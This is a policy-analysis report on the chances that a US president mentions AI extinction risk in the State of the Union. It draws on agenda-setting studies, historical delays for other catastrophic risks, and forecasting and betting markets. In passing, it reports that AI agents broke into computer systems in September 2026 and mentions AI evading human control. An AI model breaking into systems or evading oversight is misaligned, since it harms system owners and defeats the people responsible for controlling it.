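Cummins also found signs that inflation crowded out other topics. For each extra point of inflation, addresses had about half a sentence less on crime and, less certainly, two fewer sentences on health and social welfare. But when Congress had held about 20 more recorded votes than usual on crime bills the president did not back, the next address had about four more sentences on crime. Votes on education and health had no such effect. Congress has not yet put that kind of pressure on presidents over AI extinction.

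Presidents and the public can influence each other's priorities. According to Cummins, Kim Hill extended earlier work on the address in 1998 to test whether presidents were leading the public or following it. He found both on the economy and foreign policy, but on civil rights he found only that presidents influenced the public. A president may therefore raise a subject because people worry about it, and people may then worry more because he raised it, so it is hard to tell from a simple correlation who started.

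*Who Influences Whom* (Edwards and Wood, 1999) gave the press and world events a larger role. It tracked the attention of presidents, Congress and the news media to crime, education, health care, relations with the Soviet Union and the Arab-Israeli conflict. Presidents usually reacted, mainly to media coverage and events, but they had more room to lead on domestic policy. According to Cummins's account of the detailed results, the president led the media on health care, the media led the president on crime, and each influenced the other on education.

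Trump's posts about extinction in September 2026 fit this pattern, since they followed the company heads' call for a slowdown. But Edwards and Wood counted all of a president's spoken and written statements, and the address is the one he controls most. A president who usually reacts to the news may still leave it out of a speech he has planned for weeks.

Some subjects put presidents off because they are hard to explain. In *Presidential Influence Over the Systemic Agenda* (2004), Eshbaugh-Soha and Peake used the political scientist William Gormley's classification of policies by salience and technical complexity. On complex issues, politicians tend to avoid leading in public and rely on experts. They chose civil rights as a salient and simple issue, clean air as salient and complex, and farm policy as complex and not salient. AI extinction is most like clean air if the alarm of 2026 lasts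 and most like farm policy if it does not. However, the study tested whether presidents could raise media coverage, and it assumed rather than tested that complexity discourages them from speaking.

The idea that AI could kill everyone is easy to grasp, but the reasons for believing it are harder to follow. Although a president could state the danger in one sentence, as Sunak did, a sceptical listener would want to know how a computer program could do that, and explaining it takes longer than most subjects get in the address.

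### What presidents gain by mentioning it

A president has more reason to include a subject if mentioning it will change what the public or Congress does. Cohen (1995), in *Presidential Rhetoric and the Public Agenda*, tested the effect on the public by coding the addresses from 1953 to 1989 and comparing them with Gallup's most-important-problem answers, controlling for earlier public concern and real conditions. When presidents said more about the economy, foreign policy or civil rights, more people afterwards named those subjects. Cohen found no significant effect for other domestic subjects, which he grouped together. A mention seemed to be enough, without an argument or a proposal, and popular presidents had no more effect than unpopular ones. Within a year the effect had worn off for everything except foreign policy.

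The Congressional Research Service reports a later estimate by Adam Lawrence, who studied the addresses from 1946 to 2003. He found that every 50 words on a problem were associated with a 2% rise in the public naming it as the most important. That average comes from familiar subjects that many people already had opinions about, so it may not hold for a passage on AI extinction. The television audience has also shrunk. Young and Perkins, whose 2005 study Cummins discusses, thought this was one reason presidents' influence over public concern had weakened.

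Cummins found that a hostile Congress can further weaken the address's effect on public concern. When the president's party controlled Congress, each extra sentence on crime raised the share of people naming crime by 0.78 points. He reported 0.5 points under divided government, but his published numbers give 0.05 (0.78 minus 0.73). Divided government had a smaller effect for health and social welfare, and he found none for education. Trump will face a Democratic-controlled Congress in 2027, so he may find it harder to steer public concern on a subject that the other party is also talking about.

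Congress responds mainly to popular presidents. Lovett, Bevan and Baumgartner (2014), in *Popular presidents can influence Congress with the State of the Union*, compared the share of each address given to 19 topics between 1953 and 2007 with the change in congressional hearings on those topics. A popular president could shift committee hearings towards the topics he emphasized, especially in the House and in the three months after the speech. When the other party controlled Congress, the effect in the House faded later in the year, and the effect in the Senate appeared only at the highest levels of approval. Unpopular presidents had no effect, whichever party controlled Congress.

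Cohen found that popularity gave presidents no advantage with the public, while Lovett and colleagues found that it gave them a large one with Congress. Both can be true, because members of Congress can benefit from siding with a well-liked president and ordinary viewers cannot. Neither result gives Trump much reason to endorse the fear of extinction from AI. Democrats who will chair committees have already promised to work on AI, so they don't need him to raise it. He might still do so to tell his own supporters what to think of it.

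Cavari and colleagues compared the addresses with 16,450 everyday speeches and remarks to see whether presidents keep talking about the same subjects for the rest of the year. The correlation between the attention a topic received in the address and in later remarks averaged about 0.5 across topics. Health made up about 3% of the policy content of later remarks when the address didn't mention it, and about 11% when it received its highest share of an address on record, 21%. The link was strongest from January to March and weakened in each later quarter.

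That study can't show whether a president's remarks in September predict his address the next winter, because the researchers compared each address with later speeches, not earlier ones. They accept that presidents may use minor speeches to test ideas before an address, but they did not measure how often this happens. Their main comparison also leaves out speeches at the United Nations, press conferences and social media posts, where Trump has made most of his remarks about AI extinction.

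Presidents also tell different audiences about different priorities. Russell and Eissler (2022), in *Conditional Presidential Priorities*, compared the address with the budget message, a written statement that presidents send to Congress with their spending plans. The two agendas differed over more than 35 years. Russell and Eissler attribute this to audience, since presidents write the budget message for Congress, agencies, lobbyists and reporters but aim the address at the public. The difference in audience could also explain why Biden addressed AI evading human control in an executive order but not in his speeches.

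### Six factors, applied to AI extinction

Six factors seem to help a problem get into the address. The evidence is strongest for salience and events, though nearly all of it is correlational. The case for the others rests mostly on theory, custom and readings of past speeches.

Salience seems to matter more when a danger touches daily life. Research on presidents' budget proposals found them more responsive to public opinion on issues that people know from experience. Research on AI suggests something similar. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) identified three prominent ways of presenting AI: economic, geopolitical and ethical. According to Signé's summary, Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the attention of members of Congress only when people were discussing its economic side. If presidents are similar, electricity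 bills will remain more likely than extinction to enter the address, even though more people now worry about both.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that pushes a problem up the agenda. Cavari and colleagues found that crime rose from just over 1% of the policy content in Obama's everyday remarks to nearly 8% after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, and from nothing to 10% in the quarter after the Charleston church shooting of 2015. But Thomas Birkland, whose work Signé reviews, found that such events don't automatically open a policy window, and are more likely to if the causes and harms are clear and organised groups are ready to act. Groups were ready in September 2026, but the harm was less clear, because the AI agents had broken into computer systems and had not hurt anyone.

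The company heads who called for a slowdown probably made more difference than the break-ins. Khanal and colleagues (2025), also in Signé's review, describe big technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" that can choose the problem, supply the solution and pay for the lobbying. Trump answered Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown within two days, which shows how quickly such a company can reach a president. Trump would find it hard to ignore another warning from chief executives just before the address.

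A president with a proposal to announce has a reason to raise its subject. According to the Congressional Research Service, second-term addresses have averaged 40 policy requests, compared with 29 in the middle of a first term. Congress passed about 39% of the proposals in the addresses from 1965 to 2015 and about 32% of those in second terms, so presidents don't limit themselves to requests they expect to win. They also focus more on defence and foreign policy in their second terms. An agreement with China on AI would suit a second-term address better than a domestic licensing law, although a president could present the agreement as a security deal without mentioning extinction.

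A party owns an issue when voters associate the issue with that party and trust it to handle it. Signé cites work by Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis, who expect a subject to do better when the governing party owns it, when it matches the national mood and when few organised groups oppose it. They offer this as a proposition for others to test. Neither party clearly owned AI safety in December 2026, but Democrats were closer to doing so. The best-funded political committee on the subject opposed strict rules.

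Guests became part of the address in 1982, when Reagan introduced Lenny Skutnik, a government employee who had dived into the freezing Potomac River to rescue a survivor of a plane crash. Speechwriters still call such guests "Lenny Skutniks". They usually illustrate a point the president already wants to make, so a lack of suitable guests does little to explain why a subject is left out. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment that also suggests victims are not essential. Stories raised state legislators' engagement with AI policy by 34% over a control group, and expert information raised it by 28%, a small difference. The experiment measured what state legislators chose to read, which may not predict what presidents choose to say.

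The table applies the six factors separately to endorsing mentions, in which the president treats the risk as real, and dismissive mentions, in which he rejects it. The judgements about AI are this report's own reading of events up to early December 2026.

| Factor | AI extinction in December 2026 | Endorsing mention | Dismissive mention | Evidence that the factor matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Many worried when asked; very few named AI first in 2025 | Helps a little | Helps a little | Correlational; strong for education, weak for crime, absent for health |
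| Focusing event | Break-ins and industry warnings, with no deaths | Helps if attention lasts | Helps if attention lasts | Correlational, plus single cases such as Sandy Hook |
| Proposal to announce | Accord, with standards due on 31 January 2027 | Helps, but he can announce it without mentioning extinction | Not needed | Thin; based on counts of requests in past speeches |
| Party ownership | Democrats lead the calls for rules; Republicans divided | Hurts under Trump | Helps, as an attack on opponents | Thin; a proposition with little testing on speeches |
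| Fit with the message | Trump promises growth and victory over China | Hurts | Helps | Thin; drawn from the usual tone of addresses |
| Guest or victim | No victims; scientists and former employees could attend | Hurts a little | Not needed | Thin; a custom, and one experiment on state legislators |

The studies share an important weakness. Researchers chose subjects that presidents had talked about many times, since a statistical model can't explain changes in something that never varies. Nobody seems to have compared the problems that got into the address with those that presidents could have mentioned but never did. Without that comparison, a factor may look like a cause of entry when it is just as common among the problems that speechwriters left out.

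Agenda-setting research also includes little about ridicule. Kingdon explained how a problem gets onto the list of things that government might act on, and Cavari and colleagues deliberately ignored which side a president takes. Trump can call the fear of extinction a hoax in front of Congress without a bill, a guest or a sympathetic public. He needs only an audience that has heard of the fear and opponents he wants to attack, and he had both in December 2026.

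## How long did other great dangers take to enter the address?

Presidents have taken from under two years to several decades to mention a great danger in the State of the Union address after scientists raised a public alarm. Harry Truman had spoken to Congress about the fear of atomic power by 1947. Bill Clinton was apparently the first to name climate change in a spoken address, in 1997, nine years after the testimony that made it national news. No president seems to have mentioned the danger of an asteroid strike in the address. Nuclear war is the only one of these dangers that a president soon described as a threat to civilisation.

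### Nuclear war

Scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb began campaigning publicly for international control within months of its use in August 1945. That October, Truman told Congress in a special message that society had never faced "a power so full of potential danger" and also so full of promise (Truman Library, 1945). He sent his 1946 State of the Union message in writing, combined with the budget, according to the text at Project Gutenberg. In his January 1947 address, delivered in person 17 months after Hiroshima, he said that fear would overshadow the peaceful uses of atomic power until governments agreed on how to control it.

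Truman went further in January 1950, a few months after the Soviet Union's first atomic test. He said that man had "mastered new powers" and that if man used them foolishly, "they may destroy him" (Teaching American History, *State of the Union Address*, 1950). Truman didn't name the bomb in those sentences, but few listeners can have missed the meaning. The same statement about AI would count as an endorsing mention.

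Truman's most explicit warning came in January 1953, less than two weeks before he left office. HISTORY.com's *President Truman announces U.S. has developed hydrogen bomb* (2009) says he gave it "before Congress", but the American Presidency Project lists it as a written message. Truman wrote that American scientists had tested a thermonuclear weapon at Eniwetok, in the Pacific, and that a future war could "destroy the very structure of a civilization". In May 1951 he had already told a civil defence conference that the destruction "of civilization as we know it" was a real possibility (Truman (1951)).

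In the 1953 message, Truman also warned of a catastrophe while defending the race towards it. He said his government had known before the first successful test that atomic energy "spelled terrible danger for all mankind" without international control. It had proposed such control at the United Nations, but the Soviet Union had refused. "We had no alternative, then, but to press on," he wrote, adding that no lead in the race could be more than temporary. Trump makes a similar argument about China but denies the danger, which Truman did not need to do. Truman had some advantages, though, because his government owned the weapons and he had no companies to restrain. Hiroshima had also already shown that the technology could kill.

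Ronald Reagan raised nuclear war for a different purpose on 25 January 1984. In a part of his speech directed to the people of the Soviet Union, he described the only sane policy for preserving civilisation: "A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." By then a large movement was demanding that both countries freeze their arsenals. About a million people had rallied in New York in June 1982, and in November 1983 a huge television audience had watched *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas.

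In March 1983 Reagan told a meeting of evangelical Christians that a nuclear freeze would be "a very dangerous fraud". Ten months later, with an election approaching, he expressed much the same fear as the freeze campaigners in his State of the Union address, but still rejected their remedy. A president can attack the people who warn of a danger and later endorse the warning. But Reagan never called the danger itself a hoax, so Trump would have to retract more than Reagan did to make a similar change.

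### Climate change before 1997

How long climate change took to enter the address depends heavily on when the alarm began. *The Discovery of Global Warming*, a history published by the American Institute of Physics, credits G. S. Callendar, an engineer who worked in his spare time, with the most important research on the greenhouse effect in the early twentieth century. He thought the warming would do good, so he raised no alarm. On 8 February 1965, Lyndon Johnson told Congress in a special message that his generation had altered the atmosphere. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *A 50th Anniversary Few Remember* (2015) calls this the first time a president warned the nation about carbon dioxide. The message came a month after Johnson's State of the Union address.

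The most common starting point for climate change is June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that people were warming the world. Yeo, Pearce and Gabbatiss (2016) found in *State of the Union*, a review for the climate website Carbon Brief, that no president explicitly included climate change in the address until 1997. But their timeline starts in 1989, and an earlier written message came close to doing so.

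On 16 January 1981, four days before he left office, Jimmy Carter sent Congress a long written message, which is included in *State of the Union Addresses of Jimmy Carter*. He hoped later generations would be able to say that Americans of the 1980s "faced squarely such worldwide problems" as the loss of forests, acid rain, "carbon dioxide build-up" and nuclear proliferation. Next, he hoped they could say that those Americans had protected "the existence of our own species on this earth". The environment sections of his 1978, 1979 and 1980 messages did not mention carbon dioxide. The subject probably reached the 1981 message through his advisers at the Council on Environmental Quality, whose report *Global Energy Futures and the Carbon Dioxide Problem* warned that month of "potentially severe long-term risks to the global climate".

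Carter named the cause of climate change without saying what it causes, and few people can have read the message, so it is better to treat his phrase as an early reference to the subject than as a first warning. It still came 16 years before Clinton's. Carter and Truman both put some of their gravest language into written messages in their last days in office, when they had no more votes to win and no audience in the chamber.

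As a candidate in 1988, George H. W. Bush promised to act on global warming. He said that people who felt powerless against the greenhouse effect were forgetting "the White House effect", according to *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy* (Waldman and Hulac, 2018). He also promised a global conference at the White House at which "we will talk about global warming".

George H.W. Bush's first State of the Union address, on 31 January 1990, did not mention warming, climate or greenhouse gases. He announced "over $1 billion for global change research", money to plant a billion trees a year, and a Cabinet seat for the Environmental Protection Agency (*State of the Union Addresses*, Bush, 2004). "Global change" was the government's name for a research programme that was largely about the climate. Bush made that link a week later in remarks to the United Nations' climate panel.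 According to the text at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, he recalled speaking of stewardship in the address and presented the research money, a rise of nearly 60%, as support for the panel's work.

Scientists on the panel could understand the phrase "global change", but television viewers could not, so the 1990 address should not count as the first mention. Trump's "industries of the future" in 2019 does not count as a mention of AI for the same reason. Bush probably chose his words deliberately. Waldman and Hulac write that his chief of staff, John Sununu, preferred scientists who doubted the warming, and that the budget office had toned down testimony by Hansen in 1989. The White House held its conference in the spring of 1990, also under the title "global change".

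### Climate change after 1997

Clinton had been president for four years, with the environmentalist Al Gore as his vice president, before he raised climate change in the address. His first reference was half a sentence calling for cuts in greenhouse gases, which "challenge our health even as they change our climate", alongside a ban on the most harmful toxic chemicals (Clinton 1997, official text in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). He had evidently not waited for public concern, because in a speech that June, printed in the same volume, he said that the government first had to convince Americans and Congress that the problem was "real and imminent".

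The language then quickly grew stronger. In January 1998, weeks after governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol on cutting emissions, Clinton called global warming "the gathering crisis that requires worldwide action" (quoted in Kloor (2011), *Fade to Black*). Two years later he forecast deadly heat waves and flooded coasts, and criticised those, including "some people in this chamber", who believed that cutting emissions must slow the economy (Clinton (2000), in *State of the Union (Global Warming)*).

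George W. Bush did not raise climate change in the address until 2007, when he promised that new technologies would help "to confront the serious challenge of global climate change". Mooney (2007), in *SOTU*, called his treatment of the subject "pretty uninspiring". Officials abroad took the phrase more seriously. The Washington Times (2007) reported that Tony Blair told the House of Commons the whole debate was moving in "a completely different and more positive direction", and that the UN's climate chief thought it significant that Bush had linked his energy policies to the climate for the first time. Even a few vague words in the address can affect diplomacy, at least when the president has avoided the subject before.

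Barack Obama asked for a climate bill in 2010, but it died in the Senate that summer. In January 2011, with Republicans newly in control of the House, he left out climate change and talked about clean energy instead. He raised it again in 2012, and in 2014 he declared that "the debate is settled". The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, complained in *The State of Our Union Is Hot* (2015) that until then he had never given climate change more than a few seconds.

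On 20 January 2015, Obama said that no challenge "poses a greater threat to future generations than climate change". This was his strongest statement on climate in an address, and he made it to a Congress where Republicans already held the House and had just taken the Senate. He and China's leader had agreed on emissions targets two months earlier, and PBS noted that his administration had announced limits on methane from gas drilling the week before the address. Some politicians avoided the question of climate change by saying they were not scientists. Obama replied, "Well, I'm not a scientist, either," but said he knew a lot of good ones.

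Taken literally, the 2015 statement ranks climate change above nuclear war. But Obama went on to list its effects as rising seas, drought, floods, migration, conflict and hunger, and he did not suggest that civilisation might end. The following year he emphasised economic opportunity over catastrophe, according to Scientific American's *Obama Forecasts Economic Opportunity in Fighting Global Warming*.

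Climate change dropped out of the address when Trump took office. The Western Journal's *Trump Gave First SOTU Address in 8 Years That Didn't Mention Climate* noted its absence in 2018, though Obama had also left it out in 2011. Trump omitted it again in 2019 and 2020. Joe Biden brought it back in 2022, at more length than the "throwaway platitude or two" that Dykstra, in *SOTU, IPCC, AWOL, and an OMG*, considered traditional. In 2023 he called the climate crisis "an existential threat", 35 years after Hansen's testimony and 26 years after Clinton's half-sentence.

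Party explains much of this. Between 1997 and 2024, Democratic presidents named climate change, global warming or greenhouse gases in 13 of their 14 State of the Union addresses, and Republicans in two of their ten. But Jerry Taylor, a former climate sceptic who now works to persuade conservatives, told Waldman and Hulac that the issue "could have gone either way" under the elder Bush. Once the parties had divided, the result of the last election predicted what the address said about climate much better than the state of the science did. Republicans in Congress are now split over AI's dangers, so the position they settle on could matter for longer than any single speech.

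### The Year 2000 fault

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Specialists had known this for decades, but the alarm became public in September 1993, when Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, published "Doomsday 2000" in the magazine *Computerworld*. Clinton seems to have first raised the problem in the address on 19 January 1999, less than a year before 2000 began.

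He called it "a big, big problem" and asked states, local governments and businesses to help make it "the last headache of the 20th century, not the first crisis of the 21st". When only one member of Congress stood to applaud, he joked that the proportion at home was probably about the same. AIP, whose science policy bulletin printed the passage, added that the administration would not request new money for the problem.

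Repairs were well under way by January 1999. Clinton's *Statement on the Report of the Office of Management and Budget* (1999) reported that December that 99.9% of the government's most important systems were ready, up from a fifth when intensive work began three years earlier. So the president mentioned the fault in his address about two years after officials began working hard on it. He could reassure people that Social Security payments would arrive on time, and he did not need to describe what the more extreme forecasters feared. Because the date was fixed, the January 1999 address was also the last in which a warning would have been useful. AI has no such date, so a president can always leave it for another year.

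### Pandemics, biological attack and asteroids

The biologist Joshua Lederberg warned diplomats in Geneva in 1970 that new genetic techniques could produce diseases against which there would be no defence. A religious sect later released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, showing that a small group could use weapons once available only to armies. In January 1998 Clinton asked Congress to help prevent "the use of disease as a weapon of war and terror", and proposed inspections to enforce the international ban on biological weapons. George W. Bush made bioterrorism a priority in 2002, after someone had posted anthrax to politicians and journalists, though he described terrible attacks rather than the end of civilisation.

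Natural pandemics took a similar path. In 1992, an Institute of Medicine committee co-chaired by Lederberg published a warning about new infections. Obama promised a faster response to "bioterrorism or an infectious disease" in 2010, after the H1N1 influenza outbreak, and in 2015 he used the Ebola outbreak in West Africa to argue for preventing "future pandemics". Trump mentioned the coronavirus on 4 February 2020, about five weeks after the first public reports from Wuhan, and promised "all necessary steps to safeguard our citizens from this threat". The outbreak was already in the news every day, so he needed no scientific campaign to persuade him. But Woodrow Wilson does not appear to have mentioned influenza in his address of December 1918, while it was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans.

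Asteroids are the clearest case of a catastrophe that presidents have left out of the address, although the government worked on this extinction risk for three decades. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and in 1992 a NASA working group recommended a search for objects that could threaten civilisation. On 15 February 2013, three days after Obama's address that year, an object about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. Congress also ordered NASA to find most of the dangerous objects, and in 2022 the agency deliberately changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

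### The delays compared

The table measures each delay from the year scientists or other specialists raised a prominent public alarm to the first clear reference in a spoken State of the Union address, so it leaves out Carter's written message. The delay for biological weapons is a maximum, because earlier passing references may exist.

| Danger | Public alarm | What happened in between | First named in a spoken address | Delay in years | Described as a threat to civilisation? |
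|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1945, atomic scientists | Hiroshima; failed talks on international control | 1947, fear over atomic power | Under 2 | Yes, from 1950 |
| Climate change | 1988, Hansen's testimony | UN panel's first report; 1992 treaty | 1997, gases that "change our climate" | 9 | Not until 2023 |
| Year 2000 fault | 1993, de Jager's article | Federal repairs | 1999, "a big, big problem" | 6 | No |
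| Biological attack | 1970, Lederberg's warning | Treaty ban; Tokyo subway attack | 1998, "disease as a weapon" | 28 at most | No |
| New pandemics | 1992, Institute of Medicine | SARS; H1N1 influenza; Ebola | 2010, "an infectious disease"; 2015, "future pandemics" | 18 or 23 | No |
| Asteroid impact | 1992, NASA working group | Chelyabinsk; asteroid deflection test | Apparently never | 34 so far | No |
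| AI extinction | 2023, extinction statement | Summits; break-ins by AI agents | Not by December 2026 | 3 so far | No |

On these dates, three years without a mention of AI extinction is not unusual. Only nuclear war entered the address faster. But the delays depend heavily on the starting year. Climate change took nine years from Hansen's testimony, 18 from a 1979 National Academy of Sciences report that predicted substantial warming, and 32 from Johnson's special message. The AI delay is already 12 years counting from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and 75 counting from Alan Turing's 1951 lecture.

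The table covers too few dangers to give useful odds for AI. Five of the six older dangers had not appeared after three years, and none of those five entered in the fourth or fifth year, which for AI would be 2027 and 2028. But if each danger had independently had a 45% chance of entering during those two years, all five would still have stayed out about one time in twenty. The true chance could therefore be quite high or close to zero.

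The choice of cases further weakens the evidence. Most were included because they became important enough for a president to mention or for historians to remember. A list drawn up in advance would have included fears that faded. Eric Drexler warned in 1986 that tiny self-copying machines might consume all life on Earth, for example, and no president appears to have raised that in an address. Adding such cases would make presidential silence look more normal. But for none of these dangers did the heads of the responsible companies publicly ask for a slowdown, as the heads of AI companies did in September 2026.

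In the table, presidents have usually named a danger long before calling it a threat to civilisation, if they ever called it that. Clinton spoke of climate change as a problem of health and pollution a generation before Biden called it existential. A president could likewise talk about AI's dangers for many years in terms of hacking, jobs or biological weapons without calling AI a threat to civilisation.

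### Silence, ridicule and attacks on doubters

Trump compares the fear of AI with warnings about the climate, so his treatment of climate change is the nearest precedent for a dismissive mention of AI risk in the address. On 21 January 2020 he told business and political leaders at Davos to reject "the perennial prophets of doom and their predictions of the apocalypse". Two weeks later he did not mention climate change in his State of the Union address, even dismissively. He announced that the country would join an international plan to plant a trillion trees but, like Bush in 1990, did not connect the trees with the climate.

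Trump came closer to ridicule in his first-year joint address of March 2025, when he boasted of ending the "ridiculous" Green New Scam, his name for Democratic climate policy, and of leaving the "unfair" Paris climate accord. But he was attacking policies and their cost. He didn't tell Congress that warming was a hoax, though he has often said so elsewhere. A similar boast about stopping AI regulation would probably not count as a mention.

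None of the presidents considered here seems to have used a formal State of the Union address to deny that one of these dangers was real. Presidents who thought a fear was exaggerated have mostly left it out. Clinton and Obama used the address to criticise people who doubted a danger. Truman came closest to answering people who were too afraid. He wrote in 1953 that it was "no wonder" some wished nobody had split the atom, then argued that atomic power was not evil in itself.

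So Trump is more likely to follow the precedent of silence, but he has less reason to keep quiet about AI than he had about the climate in 2020. Fear of extinction from AI threatens an industry his economic promises depend on, and he has already ridiculed that fear in prepared remarks at the United Nations. However, he also ridiculed climate "prophets of doom" in a formal speech at Davos, and he did not repeat the ridicule to Congress.

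## How likely is a mention in 2027 or later?

There is roughly a 30% chance that Trump will mention AI existential risk in his 2027 State of the Union address, and if he does, it will most likely be to ridicule it. The chance that a president mentions it before 2030 could be as low as 15% or above 60%, depending mostly on which mentions and which speeches count.

### The Metaculus forecasts

All the dated Metaculus forecasts were made before Trump's February 2026 address. In September 2025, 62 forecasters put the chance of a mention at 40% before 2030 and 66.7% before 2040. Those figures appeared in a list of similar questions beside odelaney and PeterWildeford's question on White House briefings. By November, the 2040 figure had risen to 69% and the 2030 figure was unchanged. The State of the Union question's own page has also shown 41% for 2030 and 73% for 2040, but those figures are undated.

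These forecasters had considered the possibility of an alarm like the one in 2026. Another question on the site asked when concern about AI would go mainstream in the United States, and in November 2025 the central answer was 28 November 2026. But they could hardly have foreseen that the president himself would bring up extinction to call it a hoax.

Metaculus might also resolve the question as neither "yes" nor "no", for example if a president jokes about killer robots in the State of the Union. Barnett (2023), in *What credence will the US government assign to existential risk from AI*, asked what probability the government would put on such a catastrophe over the next 30 years. Forecasters settled on about 0.7%, and Metaculus closed the question as "Ambiguous" in January 2025.

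### From 40% to a chance per speech

Suppose the 40% covered the three formal addresses of 2026, 2027 and 2028, and that each was equally likely to contain a mention. The chance of no mention in any of them was then 60%. If p is the chance for one speech, (1 − p)³ = 0.6, so 1 − p is about 0.843 and p is about 16%. The 2026 address contained no mention, so the chance of a mention in at least one of the other two would be 1 − 0.843², or about 29%.

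Counting the new president's first-year joint address in 2029 brings the total to four speeches. The chance of a mention then falls to about 12% per speech, which gives about a 32% chance of a mention in at least one of the three speeches still to come.

Both results are probably a little higher than the 2025 forecast implies, because Trump gives three of the four speeches and his silence in one makes a mention in the next less likely. Suppose forecasters had seen a 50% chance that he would never raise the subject and a 50% chance that he might raise it in any given year. To reach 40% overall, the chance per speech in the second case would have to be about 42%. A silent 2026 makes the first case more likely, so the chance of a mention in 2027 or 2028 is 24% rather than 29%.

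The events of September 2026 matter more than this correction. Trump showed that he was willing to use a prepared speech to talk about AI killing everyone. A mention is also now more likely in 2027 than in later years, because the September alarm will be only five months old in February 2027 and will have faded a year later unless something renews it.

### Betting on the 2026 address

Mention markets provide another kind of evidence. A Kalshi contract pays a dollar if Trump says the listed word during the live broadcast and nothing if he doesn't, so its price in cents is roughly the percentage chance traders give it. According to Cross's *Trump’s State of the Union Is a Multi-Million Dollar Mention Market*, a plural or possessive of the word counts, but a different tense does not. Kalshi offered 55 of these contracts on the February 2026 speech, and they traded a total of $11.97 million,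 according to Shepstone's *Trump Speech Generated $11.97M in Volume, Kalshi Hourly Breakdown*.

On the afternoon before the speech, Kalshi's "AI" contract cost 90 cents. Traders had good reason to price it that high, since the Wall Street Journal had reported that Trump would announce rules on electricity costs for data centres. He did, and the contract paid out. It drew only about $65,000 in trading because Kalshi had opened it that day, while the busiest contract, "Somali", drew nearly $868,000.

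The 90-cent price was a good forecast of whether Trump would say a word, but it didn't measure whether he would discuss danger, and none of the 55 contracts concerned extinction or loss of control. Under the rules, a contract can also fail when Trump discusses its subject in different words. He asked Congress to pass the "SAVE America Act", and people who had bet on "SAVE Act" lost. Kalshi's contract on "Hoax" failed, while a rival contract on "Scam" or "Hoax", listed in Accrue's *What will Trump say during the State of the Union address?*, succeeded, presumably because he said "scam". In 2027 he could follow his own order and say only "Super Intelligence", in which case a contract on "AI" might fail even if he discussed the technology at length.

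The results are more useful as evidence of how Trump behaves in scripted speeches. Cross counted 1,312 settled contracts on Trump's remarks in all settings, and Trump had said the listed phrase in about 70% of them. For the State of the Union, he said it in 29 of 55, or 53%. The comparison is loose because the lists of words differed, but he did leave out some of his favourite phrases, including "Fake News" and "Sleepy Joe". The "Sleepy Joe" contract had cost 90 cents that afternoon, the same as the one for "AI".

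Some bettors may have known what was in the text. In July 2026 ABC News reported that the president's longtime teleprompter operator had made more than $100,000 betting on Trump's speeches. The operator acknowledged the trades to regulators, and prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s Teleprompter Operator Made $100K Betting on His Speeches*. Gulf News' *Trump suspends teleprompter operator over betting allegations* adds that the bets covered the State of the Union, and that he dropped some of them mid-speech when Trump skipped a passage. So even someone who had read the final text could not be sure what Trump would say.

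Kalshi opened trading on the 2026 speech on 9 January, about six weeks before the address. If it keeps to that timetable, prices for the 2027 speech will appear in January, though a contract on a single word would still be weak evidence of whether the president will mention existential risk.

### Will Congress invite him?

A Democratic Speaker will decide whether Trump speaks in the House chamber. Hakeem Jeffries won his party's nomination with 251 of 262 votes, and the full House votes on 3 January, according to ABC Color's *Trump y el futuro líder demócrata en la Cámara baja conversan* (2026). On 4 December, Ponnuru urged Jeffries in *How the Next Speaker Can End the State of the Union Address* (2026) to end the "annual spectacle" by not inviting the president. Ponnuru edits the conservative magazine National Review, so he objects to the event more than to Trump.

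Jeffries seems unlikely to take the advice. Popli (2026) reports in *Trump Praises Jeffries and Schumer, Sees Room for Deals in 2027* that Trump called him "streetwise" and "smart" and thought a Democratic Congress might be easier to work with than a Republican one. In early December the two had a "positive" phone call, their first since the election. When Nancy Pelosi withdrew her invitation in 2019, the speech was delayed by only a week, and the American Presidency Project describes the episode as "just a passing moment".

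House Speaker Mike Johnson invited Trump on 7 January 2026 to deliver that year's address on 24 February, according to CBS News' *House Speaker Mike Johnson invites Trump to deliver State of the Union*. There seems to be a 95% chance that Trump will deliver the 2027 address in person, with the remaining 5% allowing for a withheld invitation, illness or an emergency.

### Why Trump might bring it up

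Trump returned to this theme repeatedly in September. On the 14th, the day of his first "hoax" posts, he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who put him on speaker on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience, according to ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call*. He raised the theme again at the United Nations eight days later. Given this repetition and the length of his last State of the Union address, which ran for 108 minutes, the theme could easily turn up in the next one.

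Such a mention would also suit a State of the Union address. Michael Ricci, a former chief speechwriter to House Speaker John Boehner, told Cross that Trump's scripted speeches have more of an "us vs. them" tone than his improvised ones. Trump's passage at the UN had that tone, setting him against the prophets of doom.

He also has a record on AI to defend. In a University of Massachusetts poll cited by ITPro, 23% approved of his handling of AI and 57% disapproved. He will also have something to announce, because the White House Accord's minimum standards are due a few weeks before the likely date of the speech. Together these make a passage on AI very likely, but they raise the chance of a mention of extinction less, because he could praise the companies' new auditors without saying what they are meant to prevent.

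### Why he might leave it out

Trump's speech at the United Nations considerably weakened the usual argument against a mention, which is that presidents drop talk of extinction when they have a formal text. But he was addressing foreign governments that wanted to control American AI. In a State of the Union address, he would be speaking to voters at home, many of whom already oppose data centres, and a joke about AI killing them would do little for his promise of growth.

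Trump may also have found the hoax line awkward since signing the Accord. *Trump Handlers Cut Event* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a session with reporters that ended abruptly when one of them began to challenge the line. This is weak evidence, because his press sessions end abruptly for many reasons, and nobody questions him during the State of the Union.

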